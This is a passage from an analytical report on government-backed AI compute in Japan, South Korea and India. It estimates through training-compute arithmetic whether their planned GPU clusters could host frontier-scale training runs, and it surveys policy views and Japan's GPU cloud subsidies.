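# Sovereign AI compute programs in Japan, South Korea and India

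## How training hardware is measured and how much a frontier run needs

Sovereign AI compute usually means AI chips and data centres that a government backs so that its country can train or run AI under its own control. Governments want it because a few companies own most of the hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. Japan, South Korea and India are among the countries now spending public money on an alternative.

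Japan subsidizes privately built computing sites. It also funds Noetra, a company led by SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda, to build a national foundation model (a large general model that others can adapt). The public money could reach ¥1 trillion, roughly $6.1 billion, over five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure*.

South Korea has an agreement for 260,000 Nvidia chips, and its companies are also planning very large data centres. *韓, AIDC 체급 키웠다...기가와트급 글로벌 경쟁 '첫발'* (이, 2026) describes plans by SK Telecom for up to two gigawatts of these data centres and by the internet company Naver for an eventual one gigawatt at a single site.

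India's programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of ₹10,372 crore (₹103.72 billion) and subsidizes access to a shared pool of chips. Private companies plan bigger sites of their own.

A frontier-scale run is a training run as large as the largest by the leading labs at a stated date. Whether the Japanese, South Korean or Indian programs could support one can mostly be worked out by arithmetic. The announcements make this harder than it should be because they report chips, megawatts, money or national totals, none of which is the deciding quantity.

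### Chips, clusters and runs

A GPU is the processor on which developers train and run AI models. Three generations of Nvidia GPUs are relevant here: Hopper (the H100 and H200), Blackwell (the B200 and its close relatives) and Rubin, the newest. A cluster is a group of GPUs in one place, connected by a network fast enough for them to train one model together. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it used. Chip makers quote speed in a similar-looking unit, FLOP per second.

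Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model goes through trillions of tokens (fragments of words), predicting each one and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, whenever it predicts badly. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. It also needs many GPUs, but a few machines can handle each request on their own, so their location matters much less than in training.

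Pretraining depends heavily on fast links between GPUs. Each GPU works on its own slice of the data or the model, and after every step, which takes seconds, the GPUs must exchange results before the next step can begin. Slow links therefore delay the whole system. For this reason, a country's total GPU count can't be treated as the size of a single cluster. Ten thousand GPUs in one hall with one operator can train one model, but if they are spread across twenty halls, with twenty owners who bought them for different purposes, they can train twenty small models or serve many chatbot users.

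The rule is flexible to a degree, because a developer can split a run across several sites if it controls all of them and pays for fast fibre between them. Epoch AI lists this among the ways labs could keep scaling up. But it requires a single operator, matching hardware and considerable engineering skill. Separate purchases by ministries, carmakers and telecoms companies, even when added together, provide none of these.

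### How many FLOP a run takes

The standard estimate for pretraining is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The six in the formula is the number of FLOP per parameter per token. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token. Some publications count this pair as a single operation, but Epoch AI counts it as two FLOP to match how manufacturers rate their chips. The backward pass, where the model learns from its error, adds four FLOP because it needs two calculations of about the same size as the forward pass. One carries the error back through the layers, and the other works out how much to change each parameter. The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, which is usually a small part of pretraining.

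Meta's Llama 3.1 is a good check on the rule that training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, because Meta disclosed the model's parameter and token counts. It has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the two numbers by six gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, the same figure Epoch AI lists.

The word "active" matters because most large models are now mixtures of experts, which hold many blocks of parameters but send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, and only the 37 billion go into the formula. A model's total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to its training compute. Elon Musk has said that two models of 6 and 10 trillion parameters are in training at his company's Colossus 2 site in Memphis, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in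 *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). Outsiders can't calculate the training FLOP for either model without knowing its active share and the number of tokens.

The formula fits reinforcement learning poorly. Much of the compute goes to inference, since the model has to write out its attempts before anyone can grade them. Inference uses about 2 FLOP per parameter per token and runs at lower efficiency. Reinforcement learning is also now too large a part of training to ignore. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training, where additional compute produced larger gains.

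### What a cluster can do in 100 days

On the supply side, the useful number is what one cluster can compute in 100 days:

100-day capacity = GPUs × peak dense 8-bit speed × 0.30 × 8.64 million seconds.

The last term is 100 days in seconds. "8-bit" means the chip uses eight binary digits for each number; fewer digits make arithmetic faster but less precise. "Dense" means the speed is measured without sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the multiplications. Nvidia's marketing often quotes the sparse speed, which is twice the dense speed on Hopper and Blackwell, so using it in the formula would double the cluster's calculated compute. The 0.30 is training efficiency, the share of peak speed that a run achieves after delays from memory, the network and other GPUs.

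Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, uses a dense 8-bit speed of 1,979 teraFLOP per second for the H100, or about 2×10^15 FLOP per second. The H200 has more memory but the same arithmetic speed. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 4.5×10^15 FLOP per second, the GB200 and GB300 versions that fill the biggest American sites slightly higher, and Rubin at about 17.5×10^15.

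| GPU | Peak dense 8-bit speed (FLOP per second) | 100-day capacity of 10,000 GPUs (FLOP) | GPUs for 5×10^26 FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | 2.0×10^15 | 5.1×10^25 | 97,000 |
| B200 | 4.5×10^15 | 1.2×10^26 | 43,000 |
| Rubin | 17.5×10^15 | 4.5×10^26 | 11,000 |

The last column uses 5×10^26 FLOP because that is the size of the largest training run with a public estimate. The generation of the chip matters as much as the number of chips, since one Rubin GPU is equivalent on paper to nearly nine H100s.

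The table also shows how a national chip total can overstate the largest training run a country can host. A country with 100,000 B200s at one site could do 1.2×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, which is more than any run with a public estimate. If the same chips were spread evenly over twenty sites, the largest run it could host would be 5.8×10^25 FLOP, a twentieth as much.

An efficiency of 0.30 is probably generous for a newcomer. Meta reported about 40 per cent for Llama 3.1, but it used the 16-bit peak, which is half the 8-bit peak used here, so the equivalent figure is 20 per cent. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit, and its efficiency works out at about 17 per cent, based on the active parameters, the 14.8 trillion tokens and the 2.66 million GPU-hours that its technical report gives for pretraining. Rubin may achieve a smaller share of its peak because its arithmetic has sped up more than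 its memory, so the chip may spend more time waiting for memory. However, the Llama and DeepSeek runs both date from 2024, and software for 8-bit training has had two years to improve.

Capacity is proportional to efficiency, so a cluster has two-thirds of the capacity in the table at an efficiency of 0.20 and a third more at 0.40. Switching from 8-bit to 16-bit numbers at the same efficiency at least halves capacity. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) uses 16-bit to match how OpenAI trained GPT-4, so its capacities are not directly comparable with 8-bit ones. Training in 4-bit would double Rubin's peak again, though much less is publicly known about how well that works at the largest scale.

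An owner can also train for longer. A cluster does twice as much work in 200 days as in 100, but a run can be too long to be worthwhile because chips and methods improve in the meantime. Epoch AI estimates that the longest sensible run is about nine months, which would multiply the 100-day figure by 2.7.

Two factors increase the amount of hardware a country needs. The first is occupancy, the share of GPUs in use, which is separate from training efficiency. The formula assumes it is 100 per cent, but in a shared public pool many GPUs may sit idle between jobs. The second is experiments, because labs use a great deal of compute on trial runs before the final one. According to Epoch AI, developing GPT-5, experiments included, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though the final training run took less. OpenAI's research computing budget rose from about $5 billion in 2024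 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A country whose cluster is just large enough for the final run has no spare capacity for the experiments needed to plan it.

### From megawatts to GPUs

Many announcements give only electrical power, which can be converted to a chip count using the figures for Noetra's planned site. Tom's Hardware and StorageReview's *NVIDIA and Japan Launch 27,500-GPU Vera Rubin AI Factory* both give 140 megawatts (MW) for 27,500 Rubin GPUs, or 5.1 kilowatts per GPU. The chip itself draws well under half of this. The rest goes to the processors, memory and switches around it, to cooling, and probably to some spare capacity.

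A planned OpenAI site in Texas offers a rough check on Noetra's figure. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects the equivalent of 3.6 million H100s on 1,400 MW. If the chips are Rubins, that means about 410,000 of them at 3.4 kilowatts each. This is lower than Noetra's figure because Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* measures IT power, which covers the computing equipment but not cooling. The power of the whole facility is about 1.2 times IT power for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 times for most others. Including it raises the 3.4 kilowatts per chip to between 4.1 and 4.8, not far below Noetra's figure.

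A facility that draws 100 MW in total can run about 20,000 Rubin GPUs, or perhaps 25,000 if the building is efficient. Each Blackwell chip needs less power, about 2 kW for the IT equipment or 2.5 to 3 kW for the whole facility, but does only about a quarter of the work of a Rubin. A megawatt of Rubin chips provides more than twice as much training compute as a megawatt of Blackwell, so if a plan lists its megawatts but not its chips, its capacity is uncertain by about that factor.

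A single one-gigawatt cluster is far more than the minimum needed to train a large model from scratch, although 이, who writes for the South Korean business press, calls it the practical minimum for a giant one. A gigawatt can power about 196,000 Rubin GPUs, which could do 8.9×10^27 FLOP in 100 days. That is roughly eighteen times the compute of the largest training run with a public estimate, which would need about 56 MW of Rubin GPUs over the same period. A gigawatt is a reasonable guess at what the most advanced training runs will need in 2027.

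### How large the largest runs are

Leading labs now rarely publish the size of their training runs, so most figures are outside estimates. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run used about 5×10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. A June 2026 copy of Epoch's list, in *Power & grid demand*, has GPT-4.5 next at about 4×10^26 and Grok 3 at about 3×10^26. GPT-5 used far less, roughly 6×10^25.

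These estimates are uncertain. They can be quite good when the hardware and length of a run are public, or the number of parameters and tokens. Otherwise, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5×10^26, "speculative" and bases it largely on what comparable models seem to have used. By Epoch AI's definitions, a "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value in either direction, a "likely" one within 10 and a "speculative" one within 30. Revisions can also be large. The mid-2025 table listed GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10^25, a sixth of the later estimate, and Grok 3 at 4.6×10^26, about 1.5 times the later estimate. Even if the Grok 4 estimate belongs in the "confident" class, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.7×10^26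 to 1.5×10^27.

No known run from 2026 is larger, almost certainly because labs have not disclosed one. The available hardware gives some idea of the true size. At the end of December 2025, the largest single site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had computing power equivalent to about 470,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Running at 30 per cent efficiency for 100 days, it would perform 2.4×10^27 FLOP. A lab would seldom give a whole site to one run, but it could also train for longer. The largest run finished in 2026 probably used 1 to 3×10^27 FLOP, though either end of that range could easily be off by a factor of two.

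Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 6. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts growth at 4 to 5 times a year for the largest runs and finds that the leading machines kept pace, doubling in performance every nine months. That doubling is a factor of only 2.5 a year, so the machines could keep pace only because runs also got longer. Epoch AI calculates that longer training supplied about a third of the scaling since 2018. This source of growth runs out around 2027, when runs reach the nine-month limit.

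### The largest American sites

Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. It expresses their computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. The table lists the five largest data centres by power in late 2026, and its last column applies the 100-day formula to each whole site.

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | 100-day capacity (FLOP) |
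|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 7.6×10^27 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 | 4.2×10^27 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | 5.2×10^27 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 4.0×10^27 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 3.9×10^27 |

In actual chips, Colossus 2 comes to about 580,000 Blackwell GPUs and Abilene to about 400,000. New Carlisle gets less computing from its power because Amazon fills it with its own Trainium chips. In September Musk said Colossus 2 was already running 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 GPUs and was aiming for 660,000 Blackwell GPUs by the end of the year, according to 凤凰网's *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026). He also listed three instalments of 220,000 GB300s still to come, the last of them in December. Those alone add up to 660,000, without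 the 550,000 chips he said were already running, so he may have counted some chips twice. The 550,000 is still close to what the satellite-based estimate implies.

Epoch AI judges that its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. For Colossus 2, that gives a range of 890 to 1,740 MW. The order of the top three is therefore uncertain. It also changes quickly, as in early November Epoch AI still ranked New Carlisle first and put Colossus 2 at 946 MW.

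The last column needs more caution because it measures whole sites, and a single training run may use only part of one. Epoch AI also counts buildings up to about ten kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them. The figure of 7.6×10^27 for Colossus 2 assumes that one run has the entire site for 100 days, but the site was training seven models at once in April. SpaceX also has agreements to supply Anthropic with computing that cover about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, as 凤凰网 reported from the company's filings, though some of those GPUs may be in the older Colossus 1, which Anthropic also uses.

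Cottier found that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a factor of 3.3 a year. Power at the largest site doubles every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing capacity grows faster than power because chips are improving.

### A fixed yardstick and a moving one

A cluster that opens in 2028 will look large compared with the training runs of 2025 but small compared with those of 2028. Both comparisons are fair, but it helps to keep them separate, because the first shows whether the cluster could handle a 2025-scale run and the second shows whether it could handle a frontier run when it opens.

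The fixed yardstick is Grok 4, the largest training run known by the end of 2026, at 5×10^26 FLOP. Training it in 100 days takes 11,000 Rubin GPUs or 43,000 B200s in one cluster. A country with such a cluster has the hardware to repeat the frontier of July 2025. A higher threshold of 3×10^27 FLOP, the top of the range for 2026, allows for what the labs have not disclosed. Reaching it in the same time takes about 66,000 Rubins or 257,000 B200s.

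The moving yardstick is the compute of a frontier training run, projected to the date when a cluster opens. Multiplying Grok 4's training compute by five for each year soon gives runs too large for any planned site, so the table compares that trend with what the largest single site could compute in 100 days. For the end of 2027, that site is Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, which Epoch AI projects will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. For 2028, it is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, with a planned 2,263 MW, assuming its chips do as much computation per megawatt as those at the Shackelford site.

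| Date | Trend at 5× a year (4× to 6×) | Largest site, 100 days | Lower of the two | Rubin GPUs for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 5.6×10^27 (4.0 to 7.3×10^27) | 7.6×10^27 | 5.6×10^27 | 123,000 |
| End of 2027 | 2.8×10^28 (1.6 to 4.4×10^28) | 1.9×10^28 | 1.9×10^28 | 420,000 |
| End of 2028 | 1.4×10^29 (0.6 to 2.6×10^29) | 3.0×10^28 | 3.0×10^28 | 660,000 |

The lower of the two columns is the better guide because the available hardware limits the size of a run. It roughly matches Epoch AI's late-2025 projection that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or 1.3×10^28 FLOP in 100 days. It could be too low if labs learn to train across several distant sites or start large projects that are not yet known, or too high if they keep dividing their sites among many jobs, as SpaceXAI does. An error of a factor of three in either direction by 2028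 would not be surprising.

Spending figures do not yet show a slowdown. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But sustaining that growth requires more and more money and electricity, and the labs or their governments might also decide to hold back for safety reasons. If the frontier stayed at 3×10^27, a cluster of 66,000 Rubin GPUs would match it whether the cluster opened in 2027 or 2030. On the projection above, the same cluster would be at about a sixth of the frontier by the end of 2027 and a tenth a year later. A pause at the frontier would therefore help late and modest programmes most, an effect that only shows up when they are measured against a fixed threshold.

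The fixed yardstick is also useful even if nobody slows down, because a model's capabilities depend on how much compute its makers used and how well they used it, not on its rank among other models. GPT-5 became OpenAI's leading model with roughly an eighth of Grok 4's training compute. Methods keep improving, so a team that knows them should be able to train a better model than Grok 4 with 5×10^26 FLOP in 2028.

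## Four views on whether these countries could train a frontier model

Training a frontier model requires enough GPUs in one cluster, but people who follow these programmes disagree about more than GPU counts. Some think South Korea in particular can reach the frontier. Others think the three governments are pursuing a different goal, that a frontier model is a poor goal, or that one trained in South Korea or Japan would still depend on decisions made in the United States.

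The disagreement became more urgent in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls. The Brookings essay *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites the episode as proof that the risk of depending on foreign AI is concrete. Fear of foreign curbs on software also pushed Japan to offer its own AI to India, Malaysia and other partners that summer, according to the South China Morning Post's *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (2026). Hardly anyone in this debate thinks relying wholly on American models is safe, but they disagree about what to do about it.

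### A frontier model is within reach

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, has set the highest goal, which is to make South Korea "a leading country that sets global standards". At the groundbreaking of a data centre in the eastern city of Donghae on 28 November 2026, he called the AI race "a silent war at the national level" and promised to put all the government's capabilities into reaching that goal (The Korea Times, *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead AI race at data center groundbreaking*, 2026).

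South Korea aims to become one of the top three AI powers, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects from the Center for a New American Security in Washington. Its lead AI strategist wants "full-stack" sovereignty, which Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes as end-to-end control, with no critical part of the system dependent on a foreign company or government.

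The most detailed outside support comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. In *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) call South Korea the clear leader in sovereign AI. Its companies plan 8.4 gigawatts of data centres by 2029, rising to 18.4 by 2035, and the three analysts judge the timetable aggressive but achievable. They have identified active sites for 4.4 gigawatts. They argue that regulation is favourable, and Lee presents the data centres as his legacy project, much like the country's broadband programme in the 1990s.

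Kan and colleagues consider money an easier problem for South Korea than chips, because the government and the largest technology companies are both committing funds, while the country can't yet make competitive AI processors at scale. But Samsung and SK Hynix make memory that Nvidia needs, and Kan and colleagues expect closer ties with Nvidia to help South Korea plan for each new generation of chips. Nvidia has not publicly promised the country guaranteed volumes or higher priority for its orders.

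A rough calculation makes this view plausible. The first phase at Donghae is planned for 2029, with a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. At Noetra's 5.1 kilowatts per chip, it could hold about 235,000 Rubin GPUs, which could do 1.1×10^28 FLOP in 100 days if they formed one cluster. That is about twenty times the compute used to train Grok 4, and a little over a third of what the largest American site might do at the end of 2028. A run of that size would probably still trail the 2029 frontier, but better methods or a longer run could make up part of the difference.

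The SemiAnalysis judgement, though, is about buildings and power. Kan and colleagues do not predict that a Korean company will train a frontier model, only that the country's eventual AI champion will be very well resourced and that South Korea will have the option to expand its own efforts dramatically.

Japan has stated a similar ambition. *繞著地球看AI-從AI消費國到AI生產國* (張, 2026) reports that the government revised its national AI plan on 10 July 2026 and that an expert panel wants Japan to rank third in AI, behind the United States and China. But a country could meet a top-three target and still be far from the frontier. South Korea's science ministry counts 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea, according to Brookings.

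### The programmes are for something else

Official documents mostly describe narrower purposes than the speeches do. Noetra's public funding comes through a Japanese state agency, the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO). NEDO's project summary, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, lists goals of strengthening domestic capacity to develop generative AI, making manufacturing and other industry more competitive, and contributing to Japan's green transformation. It also says the project is meant to fix Japanese developers' reliance on foreign models as the base for their specialized ones, which adds to the country's "digital deficit", the gap between what it pays for foreign digital services and what it earns from its own.

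Noetra's roadmap follows from those aims. The company plans to start in fiscal 2026 with a model that understands Japanese well, reasons and follows instructions, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). By fiscal 2028 it wants a model that handles text, images, video and audio together, and by fiscal 2030 one that understands physical space well enough to work in the real world. None of these stages includes a target for matching American or Chinese models.

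The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots* says Japan "is not trying to build a frontier lab". The funding also suits a cautious industrial project, because the economy ministry has fixed only the first two years of the ¥1 trillion and the rest depends on annual reviews.

South Korea's programme for training models is also far smaller than its president's language suggests. In June 2025 the government announced a competition in which groups of companies build models that Korean organizations can train, modify and run without a foreign lab. The budget is about $350 million, which Kan and colleagues call "a rounding error compared to US labs". Neither the competition's goal nor that of one entrant, SK Telecom, requires a model as good as the best American one. In a technical report that CNAS quotes, SK Telecom describes its model A.X K1 as a way to "reduce reliance on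 foreign proprietary models" and emphasizes Korean language and culture.

India's aims are the furthest from the frontier. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 under the slogan "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India". Chatham House places India with countries such as Singapore and Indonesia, which want AI mainly to improve what the state can do for its citizens. India is focusing on health care, agriculture and its many languages, and is building on public digital systems such as the Aadhaar identity scheme. Subsidizing GPU time for many users suits this purpose much better than it suits a single enormous training run.

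Outside analysts add that training a frontier model would be too expensive anyway. CNAS judges that a handful of countries at most could build a competitive one, since that takes computing power, data, skilled people and money. Most of the others adapt open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, or train smaller models from scratch. A country needs all four at once, and although it can buy GPUs within a couple of years, it can't as easily hire a team that has already kept a training run going on 100,000 of them.

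According to Brookings, five American companies expect to make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI, while Japan's maximum public commitment to Noetra over five years is less than 1 per cent of that amount. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, therefore recommends that middle powers (countries with real influence that are not superpowers) give up on full independence in AI and form partnerships around their complementary strengths.

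This case is strong for Japan and India but weaker for South Korea. CNAS doesn't name its handful of countries, and South Korea could well be one of them. Chatham House says that only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier, but its account of South Korea relies on a $75 billion investment plan from June 2025. The data centre plan of July 2026 is about twelve times as large. Mission documents are also a limited guide to what a government will do with a big cluster once it has one. If priorities changed, the government could use GPUs that a ministry bought for Korean-language models for a frontier training run instead.

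### The largest run is the wrong target

Staying behind the frontier would matter less to a country if smaller training runs met most of its needs. The best evidence that they might is Motif 3, a model from a Korean startup with fewer than 30 people. Its computing cost about $15 million, including experiments, and in September 2026 Kan and colleagues rated it the best open-weight model from outside China. They conclude that every major nation could afford to train a near-leading open-weight model from scratch.

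Motif had only 768 B200 GPUs, which could do about 9×10^24 FLOP in 100 days, less than 2 per cent of the compute used to train Grok 4. The comparison makes Motif look somewhat stronger than it is, because the best closed models are ahead of the best open-weight ones. Motif 3 also did better on benchmarks than in the Korean government's evaluation, where experts and users ranked it last of four.

Indian officials have made small models a matter of policy. The finance ministry's Economic Survey of January 2026 favours many small models for particular tasks and sectors over a race to frontier scale. At Davos the same month, the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, argued that models of 20 to 50 billion parameters could do about 95 per cent of the work. If he is right, India needs very little hardware for training. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on as many tokens as Llama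 3.1 used takes about 4.7×10^24 FLOP, which around 400 B200s could complete in 100 days.

Chatham House suggests that middle powers look into distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. This saves a great deal of compute, but somebody has to train the larger model first. Distilling an American or Chinese model is an awkward solution for a country that wants independence, because the model's owner can refuse access.

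The argument in Japan centres on robots. Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, told the launch event in Tokyo that the company would pool Japan's scattered AI research and offer the world a "third option" besides American and Chinese AI (台灣產經新聞網, *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！*, 2026). By this he means "physical AI", models that perceive and act in the physical world through robots and other machines. Tamba left SoftBank to run the company and has described it as a last chance for Japan (Stan, *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*, 2026). A government strategy from March 2026 aims for Japan to hold more than 30 per cent of the world market for AI robotics by 2040.

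Brookings considers physical and industrial AI the most realistic opening for middle powers, because American companies are less entrenched there. Japan also has an advantage in data. Text for training chatbots is available to anyone who can collect it, but records of how machines behave on a factory floor belong to the companies that run the factories, and Japan has many of them. China is harder to compete with. It accounted for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and has about four and a half times as many in operation as Japan. Brookings therefore advises Japan and its partners to avoid competing on price and to focus on hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where a buyer may refuse a Chinese controller however cheap it is.

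However, Noetra's plans fit poorly with the argument for small models. Tamba says that physical AI requires "enormous computing", and in 100 days the 27,500 Rubin GPUs that Noetra wants could do about two and a half times the computation used to train Grok 4. A developer that doesn't compete with American chatbots can still need a training run that would have been the world's largest in 2025.

The more serious objection is that a country's needs may grow as frontier models improve. A model that does 95 per cent of today's work may do much less of the valuable work in 2029, especially if the strongest models are by then doing research and engineering that smaller ones can't. Kan and colleagues think OpenAI and Anthropic may eventually stop selling access to their most capable models. A country with only modest models of its own would then have no way to buy the capabilities it lacks.

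### The capability would belong to others

Building the cluster in Japan would not settle who controls it. In *Japan’s National AI Infrastructure* (2026), Shinya Kato, an analyst at the market research firm IDC, calls Noetra's arrangement "a sovereignty built on dependence". Nvidia holds the most advanced chips and the designs for connecting them, so Japan has entrusted sovereignty over its computing to an outside company. In return, Japan hopes to keep ownership of its industrial data and the models Noetra builds from them.

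Kato doesn't think this makes the project a failure. He places it between full independence and outright subordination, and he thinks how sovereignty is divided matters less than whether the project produces something usable. He worries most that the 44 companies investing in Noetra will hold back their best data or pull the model in different directions.

CNAS applies the point about dependence to sovereign computing in general. It argues that a country that builds its own data centres to escape American cloud companies "only shifts exposure from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another". The stack is the set of technologies that an AI service depends on, from chips and servers to cloud platforms and models. If a Japanese ministry moves its work from Amazon's cloud to a domestic cluster of Nvidia chips, it no longer needs Amazon, but it still needs a supplier that has to follow American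 export rules.

According to a Brookings essay, Washington could use that position by attaching conditions to licences for advanced GPUs, tightening the rules on what customers may do with them, or raising the subject in defence talks. The essay concludes that Japan's data and robotics give it "leverage, not compute sovereignty".

Tenants, the companies that rent a data centre's capacity, are another route to foreign control, and probably the more important one for South Korea. Kan and colleagues expect the country to sell much of its new capacity to Anthropic or OpenAI. Lee seems to welcome this, since he said at Donghae that the site would help attract early investment from global companies. A frontier run could then bring jobs and electricity demand to South Korea while a company in California owned the finished model.

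CNAS's "only" is too strong, though, because some layers are much easier to cut off than others. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, its users lost access immediately. If the United States stopped exporting GPUs to Japan, the GPUs already installed there would keep working. They would fall behind over the following years, and the loss of spare parts and software support would cause problems sooner, but the government would have time to respond. The United States also depends on Japanese chipmaking materials and Korean memory, which Brookings gives as a reason for restraint on all sides. A country that owns its chips and models is therefore less exposed than one that rents a model, although it is still exposed.

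### Where the views fit together and what divides them

These positions can be combined, and some analysts hold several of them. Kan and colleagues think South Korea can build its data centres on time, that a good model needs surprisingly little compute, and that American labs will probably rent much of the Korean capacity. Brookings rules out matching the United States in every area but recommends pursuing physical AI, and warns that Noetra's chips remain under American jurisdiction.

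Optimists about South Korea may also be comparing its compute with that used for Grok 4, and sceptics with what American labs will have in 2029. People who think the frontier is out of India's reach and people who think it is a distraction both expect that India won't attempt a frontier training run soon, but they disagree about how much India loses by staying out.

Three questions remain in dispute. One is how much hardware a single cluster will contain, and when. Repeating Grok 4's training run could take as few as 11,000 Rubin GPUs, while matching the projected frontier at the end of 2028 would take 660,000. Timing matters nearly as much as quantity, because if a cluster due at the end of 2027 opened a year late, its size relative to the frontier would be over a third smaller.

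Local teams may be unable or unwilling to use such a cluster for a frontier run. SK Telecom trained A.X K1 on at most 1,536 H200 GPUs, so a run on 100,000 or more would be a very large step. Willingness may be the bigger obstacle in Japan and India, because a frontier run would occupy most of a national cluster for months. Meanwhile, Noetra's 44 investors, or the universities and startups that use India's shared GPUs, would have to wait or go elsewhere.

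Whether these countries could train a frontier model also depends on who decides what runs on the hardware. A government that subsidizes a cluster can require the owner to reserve computing time in return. If the owner has leased the data center to an American lab for ten years, the government would have to buy out the lease, override it by law or wait for it to expire. In every case outside China, getting the next generation of chips will probably also require US government approval.

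## Japan's subsidized clusters and SoftBank's data centres

Since 2023, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) has subsidized companies that buy GPUs and rent them out, which has produced several clusters of a few thousand GPUs each. In 2026 METI also began funding Noetra, which plans to put 27,500 GPUs in one cluster. Only the Noetra cluster would be big enough to repeat Grok 4's training run within a few months, and Noetra does not expect to open it until June 2028.

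### How METI subsidizes GPU clouds

The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 lets the Japanese government support the supply of products that the country can't easily do without. METI designated "cloud programs", the software behind cloud services, as one such product, and it subsidizes GPUs as equipment for developing them. Companies with a business base in Japan held only about 30 per cent of the domestic market for basic cloud services, according to METI's *Approval of Plans for Ensuring a Stable Supply of Cloud Programs* (2024). The ministry feared that Japan would come to rely on foreign providers even for systems that handle critical information.

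The hosting company Sakura Internet received an early grant of up to ¥6.8 billion in June 2023, according to Global Trade Alert. METI made the large awards in 2024, when it approved five projects in April and added SoftBank in May. METI's *Press Conference by Minister Saito (Excerpt)* (2024) gives SoftBank's maximum as ¥42.1 billion.

| Recipient | Maximum subsidy approved in 2024 (¥ billion) |
|---|---|
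| Sakura Internet | 50.1 |
| SoftBank | 42.1 |
| KDDI | 10.24 |
| Highreso | 7.70 |
| RUTILEA and AI Fukushima | 2.56 |
| GMO Internet Group | 1.93 |

Sakura and SoftBank could receive 80 per cent of the total, or about ¥115 billion, which is a little over a tenth of the maximum for Noetra.

METI pays up to half the eligible cost for universities, research institutes and companies with no more than 2,000 employees, and up to a third for larger companies. Its application notes, *クラウドプログラムの安定供給確保に係る供給確保計画の事前申請における留意事項について*, list building work, computers, maintenance, staff and electricity as eligible costs, and cap those costs at ¥7.7 billion per exaflop of capacity. An exaflop here is 10^18 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision without sparsity, which takes about 1,000 H100s or 440 B200s. A large company can therefore get at most about ¥2.6 billion per exaflop, or ¥5.8 million per B200.

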